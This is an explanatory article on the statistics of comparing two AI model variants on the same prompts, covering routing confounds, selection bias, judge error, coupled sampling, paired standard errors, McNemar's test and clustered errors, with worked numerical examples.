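# Comparing two model variants on the same prompts when prompts are not assigned at random

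## What pairing on the prompt removes, and what it does not

In a paired comparison, two model variants, A and B, answer the same prompts. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores every answer, and the evaluator averages the prompt-by-prompt differences in score. Developers use such comparisons to decide whether a new version should replace an old one, and outside evaluators use them to check claims that one model is more capable, or safer, than another. The variants can be two separate models, one model at two settings of reasoning effort, or one model before and after extra training. A prompt is everything a variant receives before it answers, including the user's question, any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), earlier turns of the conversation, tools and files.

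"Paired prompts" can also mean a different design, in which one model gets two wordings of the same request. For example, *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) compared the length of GPT-4-Turbo's answers to polite and non-polite versions of a prompt.

Comparing the variants on whatever prompts each happened to answer can rank the worse one higher. This is the obvious alternative to pairing, and the records it needs are plentiful and easy to get.

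### A router that reverses the ranking

Suppose a company uses a router, a program that reads each user's prompt and sends it to one of the two variants. Prompts are either easy or hard. Variant B is better on both kinds, and the router sends it most of the hard prompts.

| | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Prompts sent to A | Prompts sent to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 90% | 95% | 800 | 200 |
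| Hard prompts | 50% | 60% | 200 | 800 |
| Average in the logs | 82% | 67% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average if each variant answered all 2,000 | 70% | 77.5% | | |

A's figure in the logs is (0.90 × 800 + 0.50 × 200) / 1,000, or 82%. B's is (0.95 × 200 + 0.60 × 800) / 1,000, or 67%. B leads by 7.5 points when both variants answer all 2,000 prompts, half of them easy and half hard, but the logs make it look 15 points worse. The logs contain no mistake, and a longer log would not help, because two million prompts with the same split would give the same 82% and 67%.

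This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups defined by a confounding variable. Here the confounding variable is the prompt's grade, which affects both which variant answers and whether the answer passes. The resulting error, 22.5 points in this example, is prompt confounding. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn of this error in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. When a router sends harder queries to a larger model, a naive reading of the logs makes the larger model look worse than it is.

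Real routers may not sort prompts by difficulty. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested a router that chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller model, using simple questions that the smaller model answered just as well. The router sent all of the maths, coding, translation and factual questions to GPT-4o, which suggests that it sorted by category and ignored difficulty. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) lists "difficulty blindness" among four patterns prevalent across commercial routers. A router that ignores difficulty can still confound a comparison based on its logs if whatever it sorts on predicts the score.

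Category often predicts the score. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that reviewers accepted 84.0% of AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) for routine chores but only 55.4% of those meant to improve performance. This gap between task types was larger than the differences between agents within most types. An agent given mostly chores can therefore look better than one given mostly performance work, even if it is no more skilled. Part of the gap may come from laxer review of some kinds of change, as the paper notes about documentation, but that would also distort a raw comparison of agents.

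### Two outcomes for every prompt

To state what the comparison ought to measure, it helps to borrow a notion from causal inference, the potential outcome. Every prompt p has two of them: the score it would get from A and the score it would get from B. Since most models choose their words with some randomness, the same variant may pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next, so the quantity of interest is the expected score, the average over many runs. The within-prompt difference is then

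d(p) = B's expected score on p − A's expected score on p.

In the example d is 5 points on every easy prompt and 10 points on every hard one.

In medicine nobody can observe such a difference. *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) gives the example of breast cancer, where a woman may have a mastectomy or a breast-conserving operation. She has two potential outcomes, her survival after each operation, but her doctors will see only one. Researchers therefore have to compare different women, and they randomise so that the groups will be alike on average.

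Unlike a patient, a prompt is data, so an evaluator can give identical copies to A and B, and neither run alters the other's copy. The evaluator can therefore observe both outcomes for the same prompt and does not need a group of similar prompts to estimate a missing outcome.

A single run, however, yields one score, not the expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each score as a mean for that question plus a random part that averages zero, so the difference between two observed scores is a noisy but unbiased estimate of d(p), and averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. The copies of the prompt must also be identical. If the prompt includes a live database and A's run changes it before B starts, B receives a different prompt.

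People rarely care about d(p) for a single prompt. They want the target average, E[d], which is the average of d(p) over a target population. This population is the set of prompts, with their frequencies, that the comparison should support a claim about. It might be next month's traffic on a coding product, or all requests for help with a particular kind of crime.

The difference between the variants depends on the target population, which someone has to choose. The 7.5-point difference in the example is for an even mix of easy and hard prompts. If four fifths of the company's traffic were easy, the difference would be 6 points. B would still lead in any mix, because it is ahead on both grades. But if B passed only 85% of easy prompts, d would be −5 points on easy prompts and still +10 on hard ones. B would then lead only where more than a third of the prompts were hard, and no one could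 say which variant was better without naming the population. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, reaches the same conclusion from work on a single model's reactions to different follow-up prompts. He ties the validity of a measured difference to a declared target population and a sampling plan, along with the outcome and the two conditions.

### When the paired average equals the target average

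Test sets seldom contain the whole target population. Prompts may enter a test set through a random draw, a keyword search, a team of annotators or a user's complaint. Let w(p) be the inclusion probability of prompt p, the chance that it enters the test set. Both variants answer every prompt in the set, and the evaluator averages the differences between their scores.

A prompt with twice the chance of inclusion counts, on average, twice as much. As the set grows, the paired average therefore settles on a weighted mean of d:

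E[w d] / E[w].

Subtract the target average and put both terms over the same denominator:

E[w d] / E[w] − E[d] = (E[w d] − E[w] E[d]) / E[w].

The numerator on the right is the definition of the covariance between w and d. So, in a large set,

**paired average = target average + Cov(w, d) / E[w].**

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, already gives this algebra for the mean of any sample. He replaces the probability w with an indicator that is 1 if the item is in the sample and 0 if not, which makes the identity exact for every sample, however it was selected. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, derive a counterpart for randomised trials whose participants volunteered.

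The paired average estimates the right quantity if the covariance between w and d is zero, which is the identifying condition. This means that prompts on which the variants differ a lot must be as likely to enter the set as prompts on which they differ a little. A simple random draw satisfies the condition because w is the same for every prompt. If d is the same for every prompt, any set satisfies it, since the choice of prompts doesn't affect the average. If both w and d vary, they must be uncorrelated.

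The condition does not involve difficulty, so a test set can be far harder than the target population without biasing the paired average, provided that the gap between the variants is the same on hard prompts as on easy ones. In the running example, the gap is 5 points on easy prompts and 10 on hard ones. Suppose the evaluator runs both variants on the 1,000 prompts that the router sent to B. An easy prompt had a 0.2 chance of being in this set and a hard one 0.8, so E[w] is 0.5. The covariance is (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10) / 2 − 0.5 × 7.5 = 0.75, and dividing it by 0.5 gives a bias of 1.5 points. The paired average is therefore 9 points instead of 7.5. On the prompts that the router sent to A, it is 6.

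Errors of that size would not change a decision, but a paired average can also have the wrong sign. If four fifths of the target population is easy prompts, the version of B that loses 5 points on easy prompts and gains 10 on hard ones has a target average of −2 points, so A is better. On a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the paired average is +2.5 points, which wrongly favors B.

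An evaluator who knows the inclusion probabilities can correct the average by weighting each difference by 1/w(p). In the set of prompts that went to B, each easy prompt then counts four times as much as each hard one, and the average returns to 7.5. As Andrews and Oster point out for trials, this works only if every kind of unit in the target population has some chance of inclusion. A kind of prompt with w(p) = 0 never enters the set, so no weight can restore it. Inclusion may also depend on something nobody recorded, in which case the weights are unknown.

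### Which variant answers, and which prompts enter

"Not assigned at random" can describe two separate faults in a comparison. The first is in how variants are assigned to prompts. A router, a user picking from a menu, or a safety filter that passes flagged requests to a substitute model may decide which variant answers a prompt. The second is in how prompts are selected for the test set. Imai and colleagues similarly split the error of a simple difference in means into "treatment imbalance" and "sample selection", and show that the error is the sum of the two.

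Their expression for treatment imbalance reproduces the error in the routing example. The two variants' pass rates average 92.5% on easy prompts and 55% on hard ones, a gap of 37.5 points. Easy prompts made up 80% of A's prompts and 20% of B's, a difference of 0.6. Multiplying the gap by this difference gives 22.5 points, which is the full difference between the −15 in the logs and the true +7.5.

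Running both variants on every prompt makes the two shares identical, so this error becomes exactly zero. Randomisation is weaker because it balances two groups only on average over many trials and leaves some chance imbalance in any one of them. Matching each of A's prompts with a similar prompt of B's is also weaker, because it can only balance the features somebody thought to record. Using the same prompt keeps everything about it the same, including its difficulty, language, topic, length and anything no one measured. All this assumes that the variant under test produces the answer, which a safety filter can prevent even in a paired run.

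Pairing does not remove the error from sample selection. This error is often smaller than the error from non-random assignment, because pass rates tend to vary more from prompt to prompt than the gap between two similar variants does. In the example, pass rates differ by 35 or 40 points between the grades and d differs by only 5, which is why misrouting caused an error of 22.5 points and lopsided selection an error of 1.5. But selection error can be large if the prompt set was built from A's failures. Such a set selects almost directly on d, since B has the most room to do better on prompts that A fails.

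Most advice on paired evaluation does not address selection because it assumes there is none. Miller, for example, assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a larger, unseen population of questions. Under that assumption, the covariance term is zero on average, and even an unpaired comparison, with a separate random draw of questions for each variant, would be unbiased. In his account, pairing helps by reducing the standard error, which measures only the variation from random sampling and does not include selection bias.

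The bias also does not shrink as the set grows. Meng rewrites the covariance term as the product of the correlation between inclusion and the outcome, the standard deviation of the outcome, and √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction of the population in the sample. Using a survey from before the 2016 American presidential election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that small, the answers of 2.3 million voters would have been as accurate as those of a random sample of about 400.

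The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If 100,000 prompts are drawn at random from a target population of ten million, the correlation between a prompt's inclusion in the test set and its paired difference would typically be around 0.0003. Under random sampling, the typical size of this correlation is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, a result of Meng's that *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates. If the correlation is instead 0.005 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the paired average is off by 2 points, while its 95% confidence interval extends only a quarter of a point to either side.

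## Running both variants on the same prompts

### Draw the prompts from a named population

A larger test set does not reduce selection bias, so the evaluator has to define the target population before collecting any prompts. The definition should be specific enough for a stranger to decide whether a given prompt belongs, such as "requests that paying users sent to our coding assistant in September" rather than "coding." The evaluator then draws prompts at random from a list of that population, such as the month's log. If the draw deliberately favors rare kinds of prompt, the evaluator records each prompt's inclusion probability, which is needed to weight the results.

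If nobody checks the prompts, the comparison may not measure what their label describes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from red teaming, in which people or programs try to get a model to misbehave. They reread a published set of 160 prompts, each meant to elicit a breach of large AI providers' usage policies. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Yet the study that built the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A paired comparison on such prompts would penalize the variant that was more willing to answer harmless questions about politics.

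### Fix everything the model receives

The evaluator should store each prompt as one record, with its system prompt, files, tool definitions and any earlier turns, and send that record to both variants, because details that look irrelevant can change the answer. (Earlier turns written by one of the variants raise a separate problem.) In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, and collected 152 ratings for each combination of model, document and filename. The same document's average rating differed between filenames by up to 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet.

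How a prompt reaches the model can matter even more. In a small exploratory check on one of the documents, Sonnet's average rating was 3.56 when the text came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, 5.57 when a Claude Opus model passed it the same text, and 4.77 when it read the text as an uploaded file. Popov attributes the change to differences in harness (the software around the model), tools and context. An evaluator who runs A in one harness and B in another is therefore also comparing the harnesses.

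The record should also include settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues treat these settings as part of the system under test. If the variants are one model at two levels of reasoning effort, only the effort setting should differ. Identical settings can still affect the variants differently. For example, a limit on answer length that A never reaches may cut B off halfway, so it helps to count each variant's truncated answers.

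### Run both variants in the same period

A model's performance can vary with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The scores showed no long-term drift, but they rose and fell in daily and weekly rhythms. These rhythms explained about 20% of the variance in average performance, and the swing from peak to trough was about 14% of the scoring scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect the rhythms arise because providers save computation when their servers are busy. The study covers one problem and one model, so the swing may be smaller over a whole test set. But an evaluator who ran A on Monday morning and B on Saturday night could mistake such a swing for a difference between the variants.

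Providers also change models after release. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tests on current models once a day in the second half of August 2026. The three best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. With so few tests, some of that movement is surely chance. In a trial run in July, however, Sol's performance may have worsened within days, and OpenAI then reported that it had changed the model.

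Other evidence suggests that a model's results can stay fairly stable over time. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found GPT-4.1's average results relatively stable over five days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had several chatbots score the same items day after day. For presidential actions, a chatbot's scores from days 25 days apart were closer to each other than to another chatbot's scores from the same day. Every model's scores jumped from one day to the next, but the items also came in a new order each day, which the paper gives as the more likely cause. If an evaluator shuffles the items in a prompt, both variants should get them in the same order.

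Running the variants together takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason to rely on their behavior staying stable over time. The evaluator can send each prompt to A and B within minutes of each other, choose at random which goes first, and spread the prompts over a week. If different providers host the variants, their busy hours may differ, and spreading out the runs keeps problems on one afternoon from determining the result.

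### Match the attempts and the success rule

Both variants need the same number of attempts at each prompt and the same rule for turning the attempts into a score. If a variant succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 392, the probability of at least one success is 0.98. The same variant therefore scores 1% when graded on a single answer and 98% when it needs only one success in 392 answers.

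The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two red-teaming methods. The study collected 392 answers to each request with the first method and judged only the most promising one, but judged a single answer with the second. It reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, respectively, and concluded that the first method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize this comparison, likening it to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An evaluator comparing models can make the same mistake, for example by taking B's best-of-many rate from its developer's report and measuring A with one attempt.

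Even when both variants get the same number of attempts, the rule for combining them into a score can decide which variant leads. Suppose A has a 20% chance of success on every prompt, while B always succeeds on one prompt in five and never on the others. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 20%. With ten attempts per prompt, A scores 89% if one success is enough and practically zero if all ten must succeed, while B scores 20% under either rule.

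Real models differ in this way too. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of a Llama 2 model, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. Over the same range, the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a finding that an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, the agent would succeed on all eight less than 2% of the time, so the successes must cluster on certain tasks.

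The right rule depends on the claim. A single-attempt rate fits a claim about users who read one answer, and an at-least-once rate fits a claim about attackers who can keep trying. An evaluator who saves the result of every attempt can compute either rate later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

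### Log which model answered

A request for one model may be answered by another. Many customers reach models through gateways, which offer several developers' models at one address. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches at such services. A safety filter may also send flagged prompts to a different model. If a random tenth of the prompts meant for B went to A instead, the measured difference would be a tenth too small. If the swapped prompts were of a particular kind, the measured difference could be too large or too small.

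The same model name can also refer to different versions over time. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models identical prediction tasks over 18 months, and GPT-4o's error differed from its average by as much as 43%. The paper attributes this to the name "GPT-4o" being switched to a different version on November 20, 2024. It recommends reporting exact version strings and evaluation dates.

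The evaluator should therefore save, with every answer, the version string returned, the provider, the time, the reason the answer ended and any notice of a replacement. The version string is only the provider's claim about which model answered. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single answer can reveal a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It proposes a statistical test that looks for answers that are improbable for the claimed model. When 10% of the answers were substituted, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on services that made no substitutions. Such an audit makes sense when the evaluator has reason to doubt a gateway, but if the developer sells access directly, it is simpler to avoid the gateway.

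### Score without knowing the variant

Knowing where an answer came from may affect how a judge scores it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models rated sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. The models had picked the elements from a fixed list, so the sets showed no one's writing style. Each judge rated sets of matched quality, sometimes labeled "your own selection" and sometimes "another language model". The average rating was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher ratings on average to sets labeled as their own.

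When a new version is compared with an old one, labels showing which is newer can also bias the judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges shift their verdicts toward answers labelled as recent and rarely mention the label in their written reasons, so reading those reasons is a poor check for this bias. The evaluator also cannot subtract a standard correction, because the filename effects that Popov measured differed in size and direction between judges and between documents.

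To hide which variant wrote each answer, the evaluator gives each answer a random identifier, removes model names from filenames and text, and mixes the two variants' answers together. If the judge sees both answers at once, their order should be random, because judges tend to favor answers in a particular position. Judges can still recognize a variant by its style, which blinding does little to prevent.

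### Judge error that differs by variant

A blind judge can still make more mistakes on one variant's answers than on the other's. Suppose the judge only passes or fails each answer. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it passes. Then, on average,

**measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).**

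Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it estimates the rate as 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. These figures determine the judge's error rates on each system.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
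| Measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge counts too few successes for A and too many for B, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. In a red-team test, where a success means harmful behavior, B would look much less safe than A even though the two are equally safe.

Pairing does not remove this error. The prompts are the same but the answers are not, and the judge's mistakes depend on the answers. Subtracting A's measured rate from B's and rearranging gives

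measured difference = (TPR_A − FPR_A) × true difference + (true rate of B) × (TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − true rate of B) × (FPR_B − FPR_A).

If the judge has the same error rates for both variants, only the term with the true difference remains. When TPR − FPR is 0.6, a true difference of 7.5 points shrinks to 4.5 points, but B still leads. If the error rates differ, the other terms can create a gap or reverse one. In the table they contribute 7 points each, and adding prompts would not reduce them.

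Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one rule-based and the other built on GPT-4, often misclassified a safe behavior specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful. In the same study, a rule-based judge measured a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, measuring 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) checks LLM judges against exam questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the same biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval −17.3 to −7.9). The judge was much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers (TPR − FPR of 0.38) than in Gemma's (0.09).

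Scoring a sample by hand for each variant exposes the problem. The evaluator draws prompts at random, and people who know neither the variant nor the judge's verdict score both answers to each. Comparing their scores with the judge's gives a TPR and an FPR for each variant. If these differ clearly, the judged difference is not trustworthy as it stands. Turning the formula around then yields a correction:

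true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With the rates in the table it returns 0.5 for both systems.

The correction needs a lot of labels. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), about 200 hand-scored answers narrow the interval for one model to less than 10 points. But the judge in that example passes 30% of answers and has an FPR of 30%, which implies a true rate near zero. If the same judge passed half the answers, the paper's variance formula would require almost 900 labels for the same width, split evenly between right and wrong answers. A comparison needs a set of labels for each variant. A hand-scored sample of ordinary size is enough to detect a badly skewed judge, but it is too small to show which variant is better when they differ by two or three points.

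Estimating the judge's error rates on one variant and using them for both saves labels but can make the estimate worse. When Fiedler did this on the biology questions, the estimate moved from −12.7 points to −33, even further from the true value. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the average of the hand scores and adjusts it by how much the judge's pass rate on all answers differs from its pass rate on the hand-scored ones, with smaller adjustments for worse judges. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction with the most favorable estimate.

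Human annotators also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that error rates computed from imperfect hand scores measure how often the judge disagrees with the annotator, which may differ from how often it is wrong. Having two people score part of the sample independently gives some idea of how much this matters.

### Coupled generation

Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise from each variant's random choice of words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this noise with less computation by using the same random numbers for both variants.

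A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then picks one. The sampler in their experiments draws a random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. In coupled generation, the sampler uses the same random numbers for A and B at each step, in practice by giving both the same random seed. Two copies of one model would then write identical answers. With separate random numbers, one copy might pass a prompt that the other failed, even though the copies are identical.

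On a prompt with two possible one-word answers, A might give the right one with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6. If they draw separately, only A is right in 20% of runs and only B is right in 30%. If they are coupled, B is right whenever A is, and only B is right in 10% of runs. The expected difference is 10 points in both cases, but coupling reduces the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09. Coupling does not change each variant's distribution of answers, so it cannot bias the average difference. It reduces the variance by twice the covariance between the two coupled scores, so it helps when the variants tend to succeed and fail on the same draws.

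On computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, coupling Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters required 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models.

Coupling can also change how models rank by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from six Llama models to 500 user questions. With separate draws, the 8-billion-parameter model tied for first place with a compressed version of itself. With coupled draws, the answers of these two models tied more often, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone. They also construct a three-model example in which the model ranked last with separate draws ranks first with coupled draws. That model has the highest average success rate, 70% against 69.5% and 69%, so the coupled ranking is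 more sensible here.

The danger is smaller with only two variants. In the one-word example, B's wins minus its losses come to 10 points whether or not the draws are coupled, but its win rate is 30% in one case and 10% in the other. Evaluators who report win rates should therefore also report losses and ties, and say how they drew the answers.

Coupling requires control over the sampler, or at least its seed, which commercial services may not offer. *Agents of Discovery* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's interface had no seeding option. The variants must also share a vocabulary, because each random number is tied to a particular token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to work character by character, but the conversion relies on approximations that might alter the models' relative performance. When two models are very different, their scores are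 almost uncorrelated even under coupling, so it does little to reduce the number of samples needed. Coupling is most useful to a developer comparing a model with a fine-tuned or compressed version of itself.

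## Calculating the difference and its error

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from the target population, gets one answer per prompt from each variant, and marks each answer as a pass or a fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 330 | 45 | 375 |
| A fails | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

A passes 75% of the prompts and B passes 80%, so the estimated difference is 5 percentage points. A new draw of 500 prompts or a second run on the same 500 would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures this variation.

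### The paired standard error

Each prompt yields one difference, B's score minus A's. It is +1 on the 70 prompts that only B passed, −1 on the 45 that only A passed, and 0 on the other 385. Miller treats these differences as the data and takes the standard error of their mean:

**SE = √(variance of the differences / n)**

where n is the number of prompts. The average squared difference is 115/500, or 0.23. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.05², leaves a variance of 0.2275, and √(0.2275/500) is 0.0213, or 2.13 points. (Miller divides by n − 1 when computing the variance, which gives 2.14.) The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.8 to 9.2 points. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target average.

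Ignoring the pairing would mean computing a separate standard error for each variant, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a pass rate p. This gives 1.94 points for A and 1.79 for B, and the unpaired error of the difference is √(1.94² + 1.79²), or 2.64 points. The interval then runs from −0.2 to 10.2 points and, unlike the paired interval, includes zero.

The two errors differ because the variants' scores are correlated. In Miller's formula,

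**SE² (paired) = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.**

The correlation in the example is 0.35, which is positive because both variants tend to pass the easy prompts and fail the hard ones. Pairing would not reduce the standard error if the correlation were zero, and would reduce it to 1.2 points if the correlation were 0.8. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

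Published comparisons often give only the pass rates and the number of prompts. For these, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that, with one answer per prompt, the paired error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's own score. In the example, the rule gives 1.94 points, close to 2.13. Wang checked the rule only on tests with right and wrong answers.

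To correct for unequal inclusion probabilities, the evaluator can weight each difference d by v = 1/w(p). The standard error of the weighted average is then √(Σv²(d − average)²) / Σv. If the weights are equal, this is the same as the formula above.

### McNemar's test

For pass/fail scores, the standard significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the discordant pairs. If the variants were equally good, a discordant prompt would be as likely to favor A as B, and the 115 in the example would split about evenly. The test statistic is

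(70 − 45)² / (70 + 45) = 5.43.

If the variants were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). An exact version of the test, which treats each discordant prompt as a coin flip, gives about 0.025. The exact version is safer when there are few discordant pairs, and the software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to it below 25. The two versions can give p-values on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold, which is a good reason not to treat it as a sharp cutoff. For two models 0.46 points apart on a test of about 10,000 questions, Kotawala got 0.049 from one version and 0.054 from the other.

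Very small tests can detect only large differences. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates this limit for comparisons on 60 tasks. The smallest significant result is six discordant pairs (tasks that one variant passes and the other fails), all in the same direction. Five are not enough because two equally good variants would produce five in the same direction 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Six tasks out of 60 is a 10-point difference. A method that truly improved 5% of the tasks would produce a significant result only 8% of the time.

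Prompts on which the variants agree do not change McNemar's statistic, but they do change the size of the difference. If the same 115 discordant pairs had come from 5,000 prompts, p would still be about 0.02, but B would lead by only half a point. The evaluator should therefore report the difference and its interval alongside the p-value.

It also helps to report the two discordant counts, because a small difference can hide large changes in both directions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it scored lower in physics but higher in law, economics and psychology. Counts from single answers measure such changes only roughly. A quarter of the questions on which the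 versions differed in a single-answer run showed no reliable change over ten answers, and the single-answer run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

### Several answers per prompt

A prompt can be discordant because B is better at it, or because A had an unlucky run. The variance of 0.2275 therefore has two sources: the within-prompt difference d(p) varies from prompt to prompt, and each variant's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run. Miller separates the two. If A answers each prompt K_A times and B answers it K_B times, then

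**SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n.**

Here ω² is the variance of d(p) across prompts, and σ² is a variant's run-to-run variance on the same prompt, averaged over all prompts.

With one answer per prompt from each variant, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of the three terms. Suppose σ² is estimated at 0.08 for each variant from a pilot with repeated answers, which leaves 0.0675 for ω². Five answers per prompt from each variant would then lower the standard error from 2.13 points to 1.41, and ten would lower it to 1.29. Lowering it below 1.16 would require more prompts, because extra answers don't reduce ω².

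The formula holds only if the evaluator averages each variant's scores on a prompt before taking the difference. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts are not 5,000 independent observations, and treating them as such underestimates the error.

Extra answers per prompt help most when the variance between runs is larger than the variance between prompts. Wang found across a range of tests that this is usually the case in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem to be significant. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

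Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise from the answers. Doing so changes the behavior under test, and it can move variance from the answers (σ²) to the prompts (ω²), where averaging answers can't reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the noise came from the answers, at 0.2 most came from the prompts, and the total was about the same.

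Some published error bars have the opposite problem because they include only the variation between reruns. In the example, this would give √(0.16/500), or 1.79 points, which is the right error only for a claim about those 500 prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) identifies several benchmarks that report such intervals, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's intervals, which add the variation between tasks and between harnesses, overlap for all 16 pairs.

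### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator drew each prompt independently. But prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or twenty requests from one user. If B understands the document better, it may gain on all of the questions at once, so the group carries less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring:

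**SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (d − mean difference) within the group)²).**

This error equals the ordinary paired error when every group contains one prompt, and it grows when the differences within a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean.

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error of a single model's score from 0.44 to 1.34, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The ratio for a paired difference can be higher or lower than these single-model ratios, so the evaluator has to compute it from the differences.

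For groups of about equal size, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between differences in the same group. If the 500 prompts came in 100 groups of five and r were 0.2, the variance would be 1.8 times as large and the standard error would be 2.86 points. The interval would run from −0.6 to 10.6, so B's lead would no longer be significant.

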